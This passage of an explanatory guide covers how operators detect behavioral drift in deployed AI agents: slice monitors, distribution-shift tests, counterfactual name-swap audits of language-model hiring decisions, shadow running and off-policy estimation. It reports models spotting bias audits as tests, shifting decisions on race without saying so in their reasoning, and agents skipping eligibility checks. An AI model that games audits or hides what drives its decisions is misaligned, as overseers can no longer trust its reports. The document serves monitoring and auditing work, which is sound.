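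DriftInspector then compares a reference window with the current window. For a slice with $a$ right and $b$ wrong decisions in a window, it uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, to estimate the accuracy $\mu$ and the variance $\nu$ of that estimate:

$$\mu = \frac{a+1}{a+b+2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{(a+b+2)^2\,(a+b+3)}$$

The added ones keep the variance above zero even if every decision in the slice was right. With $R$ for the reference window and $C$ for the current one, the test statistic is

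$$t = \frac{|\mu_R - \mu_C|}{\sqrt{\nu_R + \nu_C}}$$

and DriftInspector raises an alarm if $t$ exceeds 5 in any slice.

If the agent decided 90 of 100 Portuguese claims correctly in the reference week and 70 of 100 this week, $t$ is about 3.6, too low to trigger an alarm. With two-week windows and the same rates, $t$ is about 5.1, just over the threshold.

A threshold of 5 is very strict for a single test but suits a monitor that runs many. One of the datasets produced 192,099 slices, for which a Bonferroni correction would require a threshold of about 5.2. The researchers chose 5 because it best separated runs with a change from runs without one when the slice was small. They tuned it on that same dataset, so another operator's data may need a different value.

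### What DriftInspector caught and missed

The main experiments used two public datasets. Adult contains 48,842 census records, from which a model predicts each person's income bracket. CelebA contains 205,599 photographs of celebrities, from which a model predicts whether a person was labeled attractive. The researchers trained each model on half of the data and divided the other half into 30 equal batches. They left the first ten batches unchanged, altered one random slice by increasing amounts over the next ten, and kept the alteration at full strength in the last ten. On Adult, they flipped the correct labels for some of the records in the slice, and on CelebA, they blurred the slice's photographs. Each window held five batches.

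The table gives averages over all slice sizes for DriftInspector and four detectors that use only the total.

| Monitor | Missed changes, Adult | False alarms, Adult | Missed changes, CelebA | False alarms, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| KSWIN | 39.4% | 41.5% | 1.7% | 86.1% |
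| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% |

Page-Hinkley and KSWIN missed few changes on CelebA only because they raised alarms in most runs, including those without a change. On Adult, DriftInspector did better than the other methods when the altered slice was small, but the methods were almost equally good once the slice held about 10% of the records. The averages therefore depend heavily on which slice sizes the researchers tested.

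The small number of cases helps explain DriftInspector's own misses. A window on Adult held about 4,070 records, so a slice with 1% of them had about 41. If the model was right on 37 of those 41 (90%) in the reference window, it has to be right on 17 or fewer (about 41%) in the current one before $t$ exceeds 5 and DriftInspector raises an alarm. The windows on CelebA were four times as large, which probably explains part of the better result there.

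An alarm is more useful if it identifies the affected group. In one run, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with big lips, wavy hair and lipstick, which made up 7.5% of the test photographs. Accuracy in that slice fell by 62 points, but 16 other slices had a higher $t$, many of them narrower versions of the same group. After the researchers removed near-duplicate slices, the altered slice ranked second. An operator should therefore expect to get a list of overlapping slices and have to work out what they have in common.

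Giobergia and colleagues also tested the methods on four artificial datasets in which the change affected the whole population. DriftInspector made no errors on two of them. On a third, which simulates a faulty digit display, it raised false alarms in 44.7% of the unchanged runs and missed 56.2% of the changes. All eight methods did about as well as chance on this dataset, and some of the other detectors avoided false alarms only by missing nearly every change. Each batch had only 200 cases.

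### What the planted changes leave out

The researchers altered the right answers on Adult and the inputs on CelebA but never changed the model, so neither experiment involved behavioral drift. A monitor that uses only accuracy can't distinguish these alterations from a change in the agent. The miss rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how often DriftInspector would miss a faulty update of the same size, but an alarm wouldn't show that the update was responsible.

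The researchers also altered only one slice per run, with no offsetting gain elsewhere, which is why detectors such as DDM did well on large slices. If a rise in accuracy on English claims offset a fall on the 20% in other languages, as happened with approval rates in the earlier example, a detector that used only the total would miss the change even in a slice that large. The experiments measure how well monitors detect diluted changes, and probably understate the advantage of checking slices when changes cancel out.

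DriftInspector needs the right answer for each case, though the answer can arrive later. It also fixes its list of slices at training. If the shop later starts selling in Poland, Polish claims will have no slice until someone rebuilds the list, and even then the new slice will have no reference window.

Real changes can be harder to find than planted ones. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) presents a method to identify which images in a stream have changed. The method essentially solved the established tests, but on a new test with subtler changes it needed far more images to do better than chance.

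The DriftInspector researchers also tried one case without a planted change. They trained a spam filter on the earliest third of 33,716 emails from the energy company Enron and ran it on the rest. The share of legitimate emails that it marked as spam didn't rise overall, but it rose from almost zero to more than 80% among legitimate emails containing "date" or "schedule", because the company had started sending automated internal messages with those words. This is a convincing example of a hidden fault, although the filter hadn't changed. Nobody knows how many other changes the emails contained, so the example can't provide a miss rate.

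### When each case looks normal but the mix has changed

Some monitors don't need correct answers because they look only at the incoming cases. Many of them check each case separately and flag any that look unfamiliar. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, demonstrated a weakness of this approach with handwritten digits. They set a standard detector to flag about 5% of ordinary images by mistake. When the training data contained no fives, the detector flagged 80% of the fives it was later given. When the training data included fives as usual but every incoming digit was a five, it flagged only 4%, because each image looked normal and only the proportion of fives was unusual.

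A monitor has to compare whole groups of cases to find such a shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated this kind of shift with 130,486 images of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye damage from diabetes. Their model found 79% of the cases that needed a referral among Indian patients but only 50% among Native American patients. A clinic could get worse results than in the original validation just because it served different patients.

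The best of their three methods trains a second model to distinguish earlier images from recent ones. If this model does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets differ. The table shows how often the method detected each planted shift and how many images it needed from each period.

| Recent images contain only | Images for training | Images for testing | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
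| Images too poor to interpret | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. The shift to women was hard to find because even experts can't determine a patient's sex from these images. Most of the simulations replaced the whole mix with a single group, which is more extreme than most real shifts. Detection rates fell when the researchers made low-quality images only somewhat more common.

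These methods detect changes in the input mix, not in the agent's policy, and Koch and colleagues stress that a shift doesn't necessarily make performance worse. They are still useful alongside a slice monitor. If accuracy falls on Portuguese claims, the shop could use one of them to check whether the claims themselves have changed in a way nobody recorded. But finding no difference in a sample of 100 claims would be weak evidence that the claims hadn't changed.

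### Finding slices in conversations

Databases don't record much of what matters in a conversation. For example, the refund agent may have become stricter with customers who describe damage vaguely. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that slicing by recorded properties works only if the developer can anticipate every relevant kind of error.

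One alternative is to group texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm groups texts whose lists are close together. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) formed clusters from a reference set, assigned each new text to the nearest cluster, and measured how much each cluster's share of the texts had changed. To test this method, they planted shifts in newsgroup posts and online comments by including more or fewer texts from certain categories. Embeddings from language models generally detected the shifts better than an older method based on single words. Using more clusters also improved detection, but with little gain beyond six to ten.

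That number suits a monitor of the overall mix, but is probably too small to find hidden drift. Ten clusters of similar size would each hold about 10% of the claims, which would hide a change in a group with 1%. The shop could use more clusters and compare the agent's decisions within each one. It should keep the clusters fixed between windows and form them from the customer's first message only. If the text included the agent's replies, a new version could move claims between clusters by writing differently.

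Slice discovery methods search for groups on which a model does badly. Researchers test these methods on models with a known weakness. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public collection of 886 such tests, which cover three kinds of groups: those that break a misleading correlation, those that are rare, and those with wrong labels. Water birds photographed on land are a typical example of the first kind. A classifier that has learned to associate water birds with water fails on them.

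*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four image datasets with known weak slices. The table shows four of the six methods. The first measure is how many of the ten images most typical of the best-matching discovered slice belong to the true slice. The second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the true one. The ranges cover all the datasets and model types.

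| Method | Ten most typical images | Whole discovered slice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple clustering (k-means) | 5–21% | 3–20% |
| HiBug2 | 20–60% | 25–58% |
| Domino | 41–86% | 2–58% |
| CB-SLICE | 78–100% | 66–95% |

Simple clustering did badly because it ignores which cases the model got wrong. Domino, which combines embeddings with the model's errors, often found the right group, but most of the slice it found could still consist of other images. For an ordinary classifier on the bird photographs, 53% of the slice's ten most typical images belonged to the right group, compared with 5% of the whole slice. An employee who looked through those ten images might guess the problem, but a monitor that tracked accuracy over the whole slice would mostly measure accuracy on other images.

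CB-SLICE did much better, but it works only on models that predict named concepts, such as wing color, and then base their decision on them. It also needs training data labeled with those concepts. Language-model agents don't work this way, so Domino's results are probably a better guide to what an operator could achieve.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues adapted Domino to form slices without the right answers, although measuring accuracy in those slices still requires them. They added two kinds of mark to chest X-rays, each more common on images of patients with an enlarged heart, so the model learned to rely on the marks. They treated one kind of mark as a recorded property and kept the other hidden. Grouping images by the recorded mark missed the largest differences in accuracy, but the adapted Domino's slices revealed them.

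On real photographs of skin lesions, without planted marks, the method found a slice of 738 images that the model classified with 5% accuracy. Only 17 showed malignant lesions, so the model must have classified nearly all of the harmless ones as malignant. The slice held about 1% of the test images, and grouping by sex, lesion color or lesion area did not reveal an accuracy gap this large.

A discovered slice can also mislead. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), a human evaluation of these methods found that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does no worse than usual on the full group the slice seems to represent (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023). Suppose a method returns 30 wrongly refused claims about lamps. Before concluding that the agent handles lamp claims badly, the shop should collect all of them, including those the agent decided correctly,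 and compare their error rate with the overall rate.

### Tests on language-model traffic

A language model can also label each conversation so that conversations can be divided into slices. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a Microsoft system that does this in a product suite with hundreds of millions of users. It gives each conversation 21 labels, 17 of them from a language model, for properties such as intent, subject and tone. Only the labels leave the protected environment, so engineers can compare slices without reading anyone's messages.

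The researchers checked the labels by having a model write new queries from them and then label those queries. The average mismatch, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.28 to 0.16 after they revised the categories. The model usually labeled common emotions correctly, but it often labeled rarer ones, such as curiosity, as neutral. If a labeling model does this on live traffic, it will put cases from the smallest slices into the largest.

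The labels helped engineers find at least one fault. Users complained more often about answers to spreadsheet questions that depended on formulas or filters. None of these differences was statistically significant, but engineers investigated and found that the system removed formula and filter information to save space. Restoring it fixed between one and three of the five complaints they rechecked in each category.

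Levit and colleagues did not plant a change in one slice, so their results don't show how often the system would miss such a change. Some of the labels also fail Pearl's first condition, that the update must not affect the property used for slicing. A customer may sound frustrated because of the agent's previous answer, so a worse version of the agent could enlarge the "frustrated" slice as well as change the results within it.

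Even with good labels, there are few right answers to check an agent's work against. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) estimates quality from how uncertain a model was about each word it produced. For some models, the estimates closely followed a judge model's average score for each category of real conversations, with a correlation of up to 0.91, but for others they did not. The method costs far less than having a judge grade every answer, but an update could change how a model's uncertainty relates to its quality, so the shop would need to recheck the estimates after each update.

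*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes an alarm for each cluster of conversations. The alarm goes off when a change in quality between two windows would make the observed feedback more than ten times as likely as no change would. If all quality levels were equally plausible beforehand, the ratio for a fall from 90 to 70 correct decisions out of 100 would be about 80 to one. DriftInspector would not react to the same fall, so this alarm is more sensitive, but it does not adjust for the number of clusters. The paper leaves testing the alarm's false alarms and misses on live traffic to future work.

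An operator can run such a test on its own records. The shop could copy two months of graded claims, pick a random slice of the second month, and mark 20 of every 90 correct decisions in it as wrong. Repeating this for many slices would show which drops in accuracy the monitor detects, and running it on unaltered copies would show how often it raises a false alarm. To test whether the monitor detects changes that cancel out, the shop could also mark enough wrong decisions in other slices as correct to keep overall accuracy the same.

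## Changing one detail of a case, or the agent that decides it

A slice monitor can show that decisions in a group have changed, but not whether the change came from the claims or the agent. Counterfactual tests can distinguish these causes. The operator can change one detail of a claim to see whether it affects the decision, or give the same claim to the agent's old version to see what it would have decided.

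### Two names on one résumé

Economists were changing single details in correspondence audits long before anyone tested language models this way. In these audits, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ in one signal, usually the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with résumés that had either White-sounding or African American-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

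The effect of the name depended on the rest of the résumé. According to a summary by J-PAL, a poverty research center, better résumés with White names got 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but the difference was not significant for résumés with Black names. The gap in callbacks between White and Black names was therefore wider for strong résumés than on average.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so audits of employers compare group averages. A language model without memory handles each request separately, so an auditor can submit the same case twice and compare the two decisions. If $b$ of $n$ cases succeed only with the first name and $c$ only with the second, the counterfactual gap is

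$$G = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for negative flips, but with two versions of the case instead of two versions of the agent, so opposite effects can cancel out here too.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies this test to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real U.S. job postings, and the two profiles in a pair differed only in the name. The table shows five of the models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta.

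| Model | Release | Gap in callbacks (points; positive favors White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

Every model received the same prompt and profiles, so a company that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini would have reversed which names its screening favored without editing either. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. The broader claim that newer models differ from older ones is weaker, because it rests on a single model from 2023 and the two Llama models differ in size as well as age.

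The name also mattered more often than the net gaps suggest. The small Llama model gave different answers for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of those favored the Black name and 1,460 the White name, which produces the 3-point gap. Some of these differences are probably noise. Gao and colleagues treat the models as deterministic because they switched off random word choice, but reruns of the same model can differ even then. Such noise raises both counts about equally, so it inflates the number of changed decisions more than the gap.

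### Gaps that depend on the surrounding text

A model can pass such a test in one setting and fail it in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with a simple screening prompt that included an instruction to avoid bias, and the open models they tested showed gaps in interview rates below two points. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. Across all their tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female candidates.

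The additions also interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, and came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So the refund shop could create a gap by adding a paragraph about its brand to the prompt, and an audit from before that edit wouldn't show it.

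Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning. A reviewer or judge model checking decisions one at a time would therefore see only a plausible reason for each rejection.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives a further reason to vary the context. Inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favor non-White candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led some to penalize them. An audit that pooled both kinds of advertisement could find a small average gap even though race affected many decisions.

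### Changing many details at random

The auditor can randomize several details at once for an agent that chooses among options. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where an agent sees eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one for a typical customer. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, randomly shuffling the products' positions, changing prices, ratings and review counts, and attaching labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

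They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$ and sets the probability that the agent buys it to

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

The score adds up a contribution from each detail. A detail with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{\beta}$. For a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, the estimates imply these purchase rates:

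| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

A product's position affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices more than a better rating or the shop's endorsement did, even though position does not indicate quality. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect.

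Randomizing product order keeps position from distorting the other estimates, but it can also conceal how the agent decides. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) points out that an agent that always buys the first of two products will buy each one half the time if the order is random, which looks like indifference between them. The auditor has to calculate the shares separately for each order to see that the agent is choosing by position.

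### Repeating the audit on a later version

An operator can test for drift by repeating the audit on a new version of the agent. Let $G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ be the gaps for the two versions on the same cases with the same edit. If the gaps differ by more than the noise floor, the decision policy changed. As in a paired replay, both versions get the same claims and rules, so the claims and rules can't explain the difference. The policy can also change without changing the gap, for example if the new version approves every claim 10 points less often under either name.

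Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash during Allouah and colleagues' study, which let them compare how the two versions chose among the same products. The preview version slightly favored the bottom row. With the new version, the odds of being chosen were 1.8 times as high for a product in the top row as for an otherwise identical product below it. Sales shifted substantially. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper changed. A success rate that counts completed purchases would not detect these changes.

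The researchers also repeated the main experiment about seven weeks later, using models with the same names. They found no significant drift in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, placement in the top row multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.4 in the first run and 1.9 in the second, a difference more than five times its standard error. The experiment doesn't show what caused the change.

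The most careful repeat audit so far, *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models how much to invest in a startup. It kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university, with 5,400 requests in each run. One dated version of GPT-4.1 was available in both September 2025 and September 2026 and received exactly the same prompts both times.

| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
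|---|---|---|---|
| Startups funded | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Advantage of an elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Advantage of a French over a White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The advantages are differences in average investment, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. An operator watching the approval rate would have seen 100% in all three runs. The average investment fell by 4.7% over the year, which could easily pass for normal variation, but the advantage for an elite university shrank by a fifth and the advantage for French names disappeared.

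A joint test of nine such differences found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But the test used only a few names for each origin, and no single difference was significant after accounting for variation between names and for multiple testing. The evidence that something changed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change. The 2025 run also didn't record which model answered, so only the code that sent the requests identifies the model.

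The repeat run in October gives a rough noise floor. GPT-4.1's university premium barely changed in five weeks. Other models were less steady. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. An operator should therefore repeat the audit several times on the old version before deciding that a new gap is unusual.

In the same audit, the gap between founders from elite universities and other founders shifted from the amount of funding toward the rate of funding. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite-university founders only 7 points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,400 more on average. For its successor, the gaps were 33 points and about €9,400. Someone who checked only the amounts would conclude that the new model was fairer.

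Further training can also shift selection gaps in opposite directions for different groups. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, when developers train a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Post-training raised selection rates by about 11% for women and 8% for Black candidates, and lowered them by about 5% for disabled candidates, relative to otherwise identical candidates. An average over all three groups would understate each change. Before post-training, the models had barely responded to qualifications either, so much of the change may have come from the models starting to respond to candidates' profiles at all.

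These studies disagree about how large the gaps now are. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. The models may have had less to react to, because this audit signaled race and gender only through names, whereas Wang and colleagues stated race, gender and disability outright. To detect drift, an operator needs a fixed design more than agreement on which design is best.

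### What an edit really changes

An edited case may not look real to the model. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, models given four copies of one application under different names ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When the models were asked what the request was for, their answers described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. Such ties don't show how a model treats ordinary applicants.

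The researchers therefore mixed the names among applications of different quality so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level. Only 2% of the models' open answers then described the task as a fairness test. The shop can go further by taking real claims and changing one detail in each, so that the agent sees one ordinary claim at a time. It should also check that the edit leaves no contradictions, such as a new name at the top and the old one in the delivery note.

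Another difficulty is that the rest of the text may still reveal the original detail. If the shop replaces a Portuguese name but leaves an address in Lisbon, the agent may treat the claim as before, so the test will find no effect of the name. Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy for race by removing names from résumés and adding membership in a college's alumni network. Several models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

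A college can also signal prestige or region, so this alone doesn't prove that the models reacted to race. But the researchers also neutralized the models' internal signals for race, which they had located using other texts with names and explicit labels. This greatly reduced the college gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. An operator without access to a model's internals can edit the proxies separately and then together, and compare the effects.

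A name can also convey more than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers took the names as signs of social class, and found little evidence that they did. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from the class associations of a name.

Some attributes can't change alone, even in principle. An applicant who is 20 years older would have a longer work history, and a claim translated from Portuguese into English may become more polite or lose a detail. In 2017, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and had everything caused by that membership changed too. Applying this definition requires a causal model of what age or nationality affects, and people disagree about those models. A simple edit shows only how the agent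 responds to particular words.

These objections matter less for detecting drift than for judging fairness. Suppose the shop's translations always make claims slightly more polite. A single audit can't show whether the agent responds to language or to politeness. But if the gap between original and translated claims was zero with the old version and is 10 points with the new one, the agent's response to the same edit has changed. The shop knows that the policy drifted but still has to find out which feature is responsible. Recognizable tests remain a problem, because the new version may just be better at spotting them.

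### When the slice gap and the counterfactual gap disagree

A slice gap compares different people's claims, while a counterfactual gap compares two versions of the same claim. The difference between approval rates for Portuguese and English claims splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_{\text{PT}} - R_{\text{EN}}}_{\text{slice gap}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{PT}} - R_{\text{PT}\to\text{EN}})}_{\text{counterfactual gap}} + (R_{\text{PT}\to\text{EN}} - R_{\text{EN}})$$

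Here $R_{\text{PT}\to\text{EN}}$ is the approval rate for the Portuguese claims after translation into English. The last part reflects everything else that differs between the two groups of claims. Two invented cases show how the gaps can differ.

| Case | Portuguese claims | Same claims in English | English claims | Slice gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph rule | 46% | 46% | 62% | −16 | 0 |
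| Stronger claims, harsher agent | 60% | 70% | 60% | 0 | −10 |

In the first case, the old version approved 60% of claims in both groups. The new one approves 70% of claims with a photograph and 30% of those without. If 80% of English-speaking customers attach a photograph but only 40% of Portuguese-speaking ones do, their approval rates are 62% and 46%, so the change mostly hurts Portuguese-speaking customers. Translating a claim would not reveal the drift, because the agent ignores the language. Adding or removing the photograph would.

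In the second case, the agent has started to penalize claims written in Portuguese, but those claims have also improved, perhaps because customers learned to send better evidence. Their approval rate stays at 60%, so a slice monitor detects no change. The counterfactual test shows that the same customers' approval rate would be 10 points higher if they wrote in English.

A slice gap can also result from the way the auditor assigns cases. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found a raw difference of −0.32 against Black names. The Black and White names had appeared on different applications, and those with Black names were weaker to begin with. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

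### Details nobody thought to test

An edit tests only the detail that someone chose to change. Most hiring audits test race and gender. Far fewer test disability, the only attribute for which Wang and colleagues found a penalty. In the safety part of one model's public training data, disability also appeared least often in texts about how people treat a group. So developers may give the least attention to the same groups that auditors overlook.

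The attribute that affects a decision may not describe a person. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice as large as any demographic effect, although the difference between the two wasn't statistically reliable. Randomizing many details, as in the shopping experiments, tests more attributes, but someone still has to list those details, and each additional test requires more data.

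Changing the agent avoids this problem. If the old and new versions decide the same claims, their disagreements show which decisions changed before anyone has guessed the reason. The shop can then look for what the claims with different decisions have in common, and edit those claims to test the explanation.

### Running the old agent on today's claims

Paired replay does this with stored claims, which slowly become outdated. In shadow running, the operator keeps a frozen copy of the old agent and sends it each live claim as it arrives. The live agent's decision takes effect, while the frozen agent's is only logged. Both agents see the same claims and order records at the same moment, so a holiday rush can't cause a difference between them.

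Freezing the agent means keeping its model weights, prompt, settings and memory as they were. If the shop has extended its return period since then, it should give the frozen agent the new rule, or the log will fill with disagreements caused by that intentional change. The frozen agent's payment tool must return a realistic reply without moving money. Running a second frozen copy on some of the claims measures the noise floor, which is how often two identical agents disagree.

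Shadow running roughly doubles the computing needed if it covers every claim. The shop could instead send the frozen agent 5% of the English claims and all of the Portuguese ones, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The provider may not keep the old model available, which is a bigger obstacle. Of the four models that *Auditing a Moving Target* tested in 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. An operator that hosts an open-weight model itself doesn't have this problem.

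InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that the monitoring company Datadog has added experiments that compare agent versions on production traffic. An A/B test gives real outcomes for both versions, but from different customers, while a shadow run gives both versions' decisions for the same customer, but the outcome of only the decision that was carried out.

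That limit becomes serious when a task has several steps. Suppose the live agent immediately reimburses a customer for a broken lamp, while the frozen agent would first have asked whether the box was damaged. The log has no answer to that question because the live agent never asked it. Once the two agents' actions differ, the log can't show how the frozen agent would have finished the task.

In long tasks, the frozen agent and the live agent often diverge. If they choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, they will still be on the same path after ten steps in 60% of tasks, and after twenty steps in 36%. The operator can stop at the first difference and record it, which gives a reliable but partial comparison. The operator can also return the frozen agent to the live agent's path before every step and record what it would do next. This covers the whole task but includes situations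 the frozen agent would never have reached. A third option is to have a language model play the customer and invent the replies the frozen agent would have received, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulated customer is.

### Estimating the outcomes the old agent would have had

A shadow run shows what the old agent would have decided, but not whether customers would have been better off under that agent. Off-policy estimation is a method for estimating this from the live agent's records. It gives more weight to cases in which the live agent did what the old agent would probably have done. Horvitz and Thompson published the underlying idea in survey statistics in 1952.

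For each claim $x_i$, let $a_i$ be the live agent's decision and $r_i$ the outcome, which is 1 if the claim ended well and 0 if not. The inverse-propensity estimate of the old agent's average outcome is

$$\hat V_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

The fraction is the weight. Here is the calculation for three claims:

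| Live decision | Probability, new agent | Probability, old agent | Weight | Outcome | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refuse | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Approve | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.60 |

The live agent's average outcome is 2/3, or 67%. The estimate for the old agent is 2.60/3, or 87%. The bad refusal counts for little because the old agent would probably have approved that claim. Three cases are far too few for a real estimate, but over many cases the method is correct on average. The new agent takes each action with probability $\pi_{\text{new}}$, and dividing by that probability cancels it:

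$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)$$

This works only if the new agent sometimes takes every action the old one might have taken, so it is least useful when the drift is extreme. For example, if an update makes the agent refuse every Portuguese claim without a photograph, the records contain no approvals of such claims, and we cannot use weighting to estimate how those approvals would have turned out.

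The operator also needs accurate probabilities for the agent's decisions. A language model assigns probabilities to words, but it can reach the same refusal through many explanations, so the shop would have to run each claim several times to estimate how likely a refusal was. For rare decisions, a small error in the estimate can change the weight a lot. If the live agent approves a certain claim 5% of the time and the shop estimates 10%, the weight on that approval will be half what it should be.

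In a task with $T$ steps, the weight is a product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. Products of this kind quickly become unstable. Suppose that at every step the new agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the old one chose the first 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average weight remains 1, but a few tasks come to dominate the estimate. The last column shows how many equally weighted tasks would give about the same precision as 10,000 recorded ones.

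| Steps | Largest possible weight | Equivalent number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 7,350 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 110 | 460 |
| 20 | 12,100 | 21 |

After twenty steps, a week of the shop's claims would be worth about 21 observations, and the 100 Portuguese claims less than one. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the live agent's results. It is better to predict each outcome with a separate model and use the weighted records only to correct that model's errors, much as a few true answers can correct a judge model's grades. This approach, called doubly robust estimation, is correct on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. It still relies entirely on the predictions for actions the live agent never takes.

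## Experiments on agents that reach the same result by a different route

Two versions of an agent can take quite different steps and still both finish the task. A success rate ignores this, because it records only how each trajectory ends. If a share $p_r$ of tasks takes route $r$, and the agent gets the right result on a share $q_r$ of those, the success rate is

$$S = \sum_r p_r\, q_r$$

The success rate is another weighted average, over routes instead of slices. But the agent chooses the route, so on a fixed set of tasks, a change beyond the noise floor in the share $p_r$ of runs that take each route is itself behavioral drift. Suppose the refund agent used to check eligibility before 95% of its decisions and now does so before 70%. If it gets 99% right with the check and 98% without it, its success rate falls only from 98.95% to 98.70%, even though a quarter of the claims have lost a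 safeguard.

### Successes that break the rules

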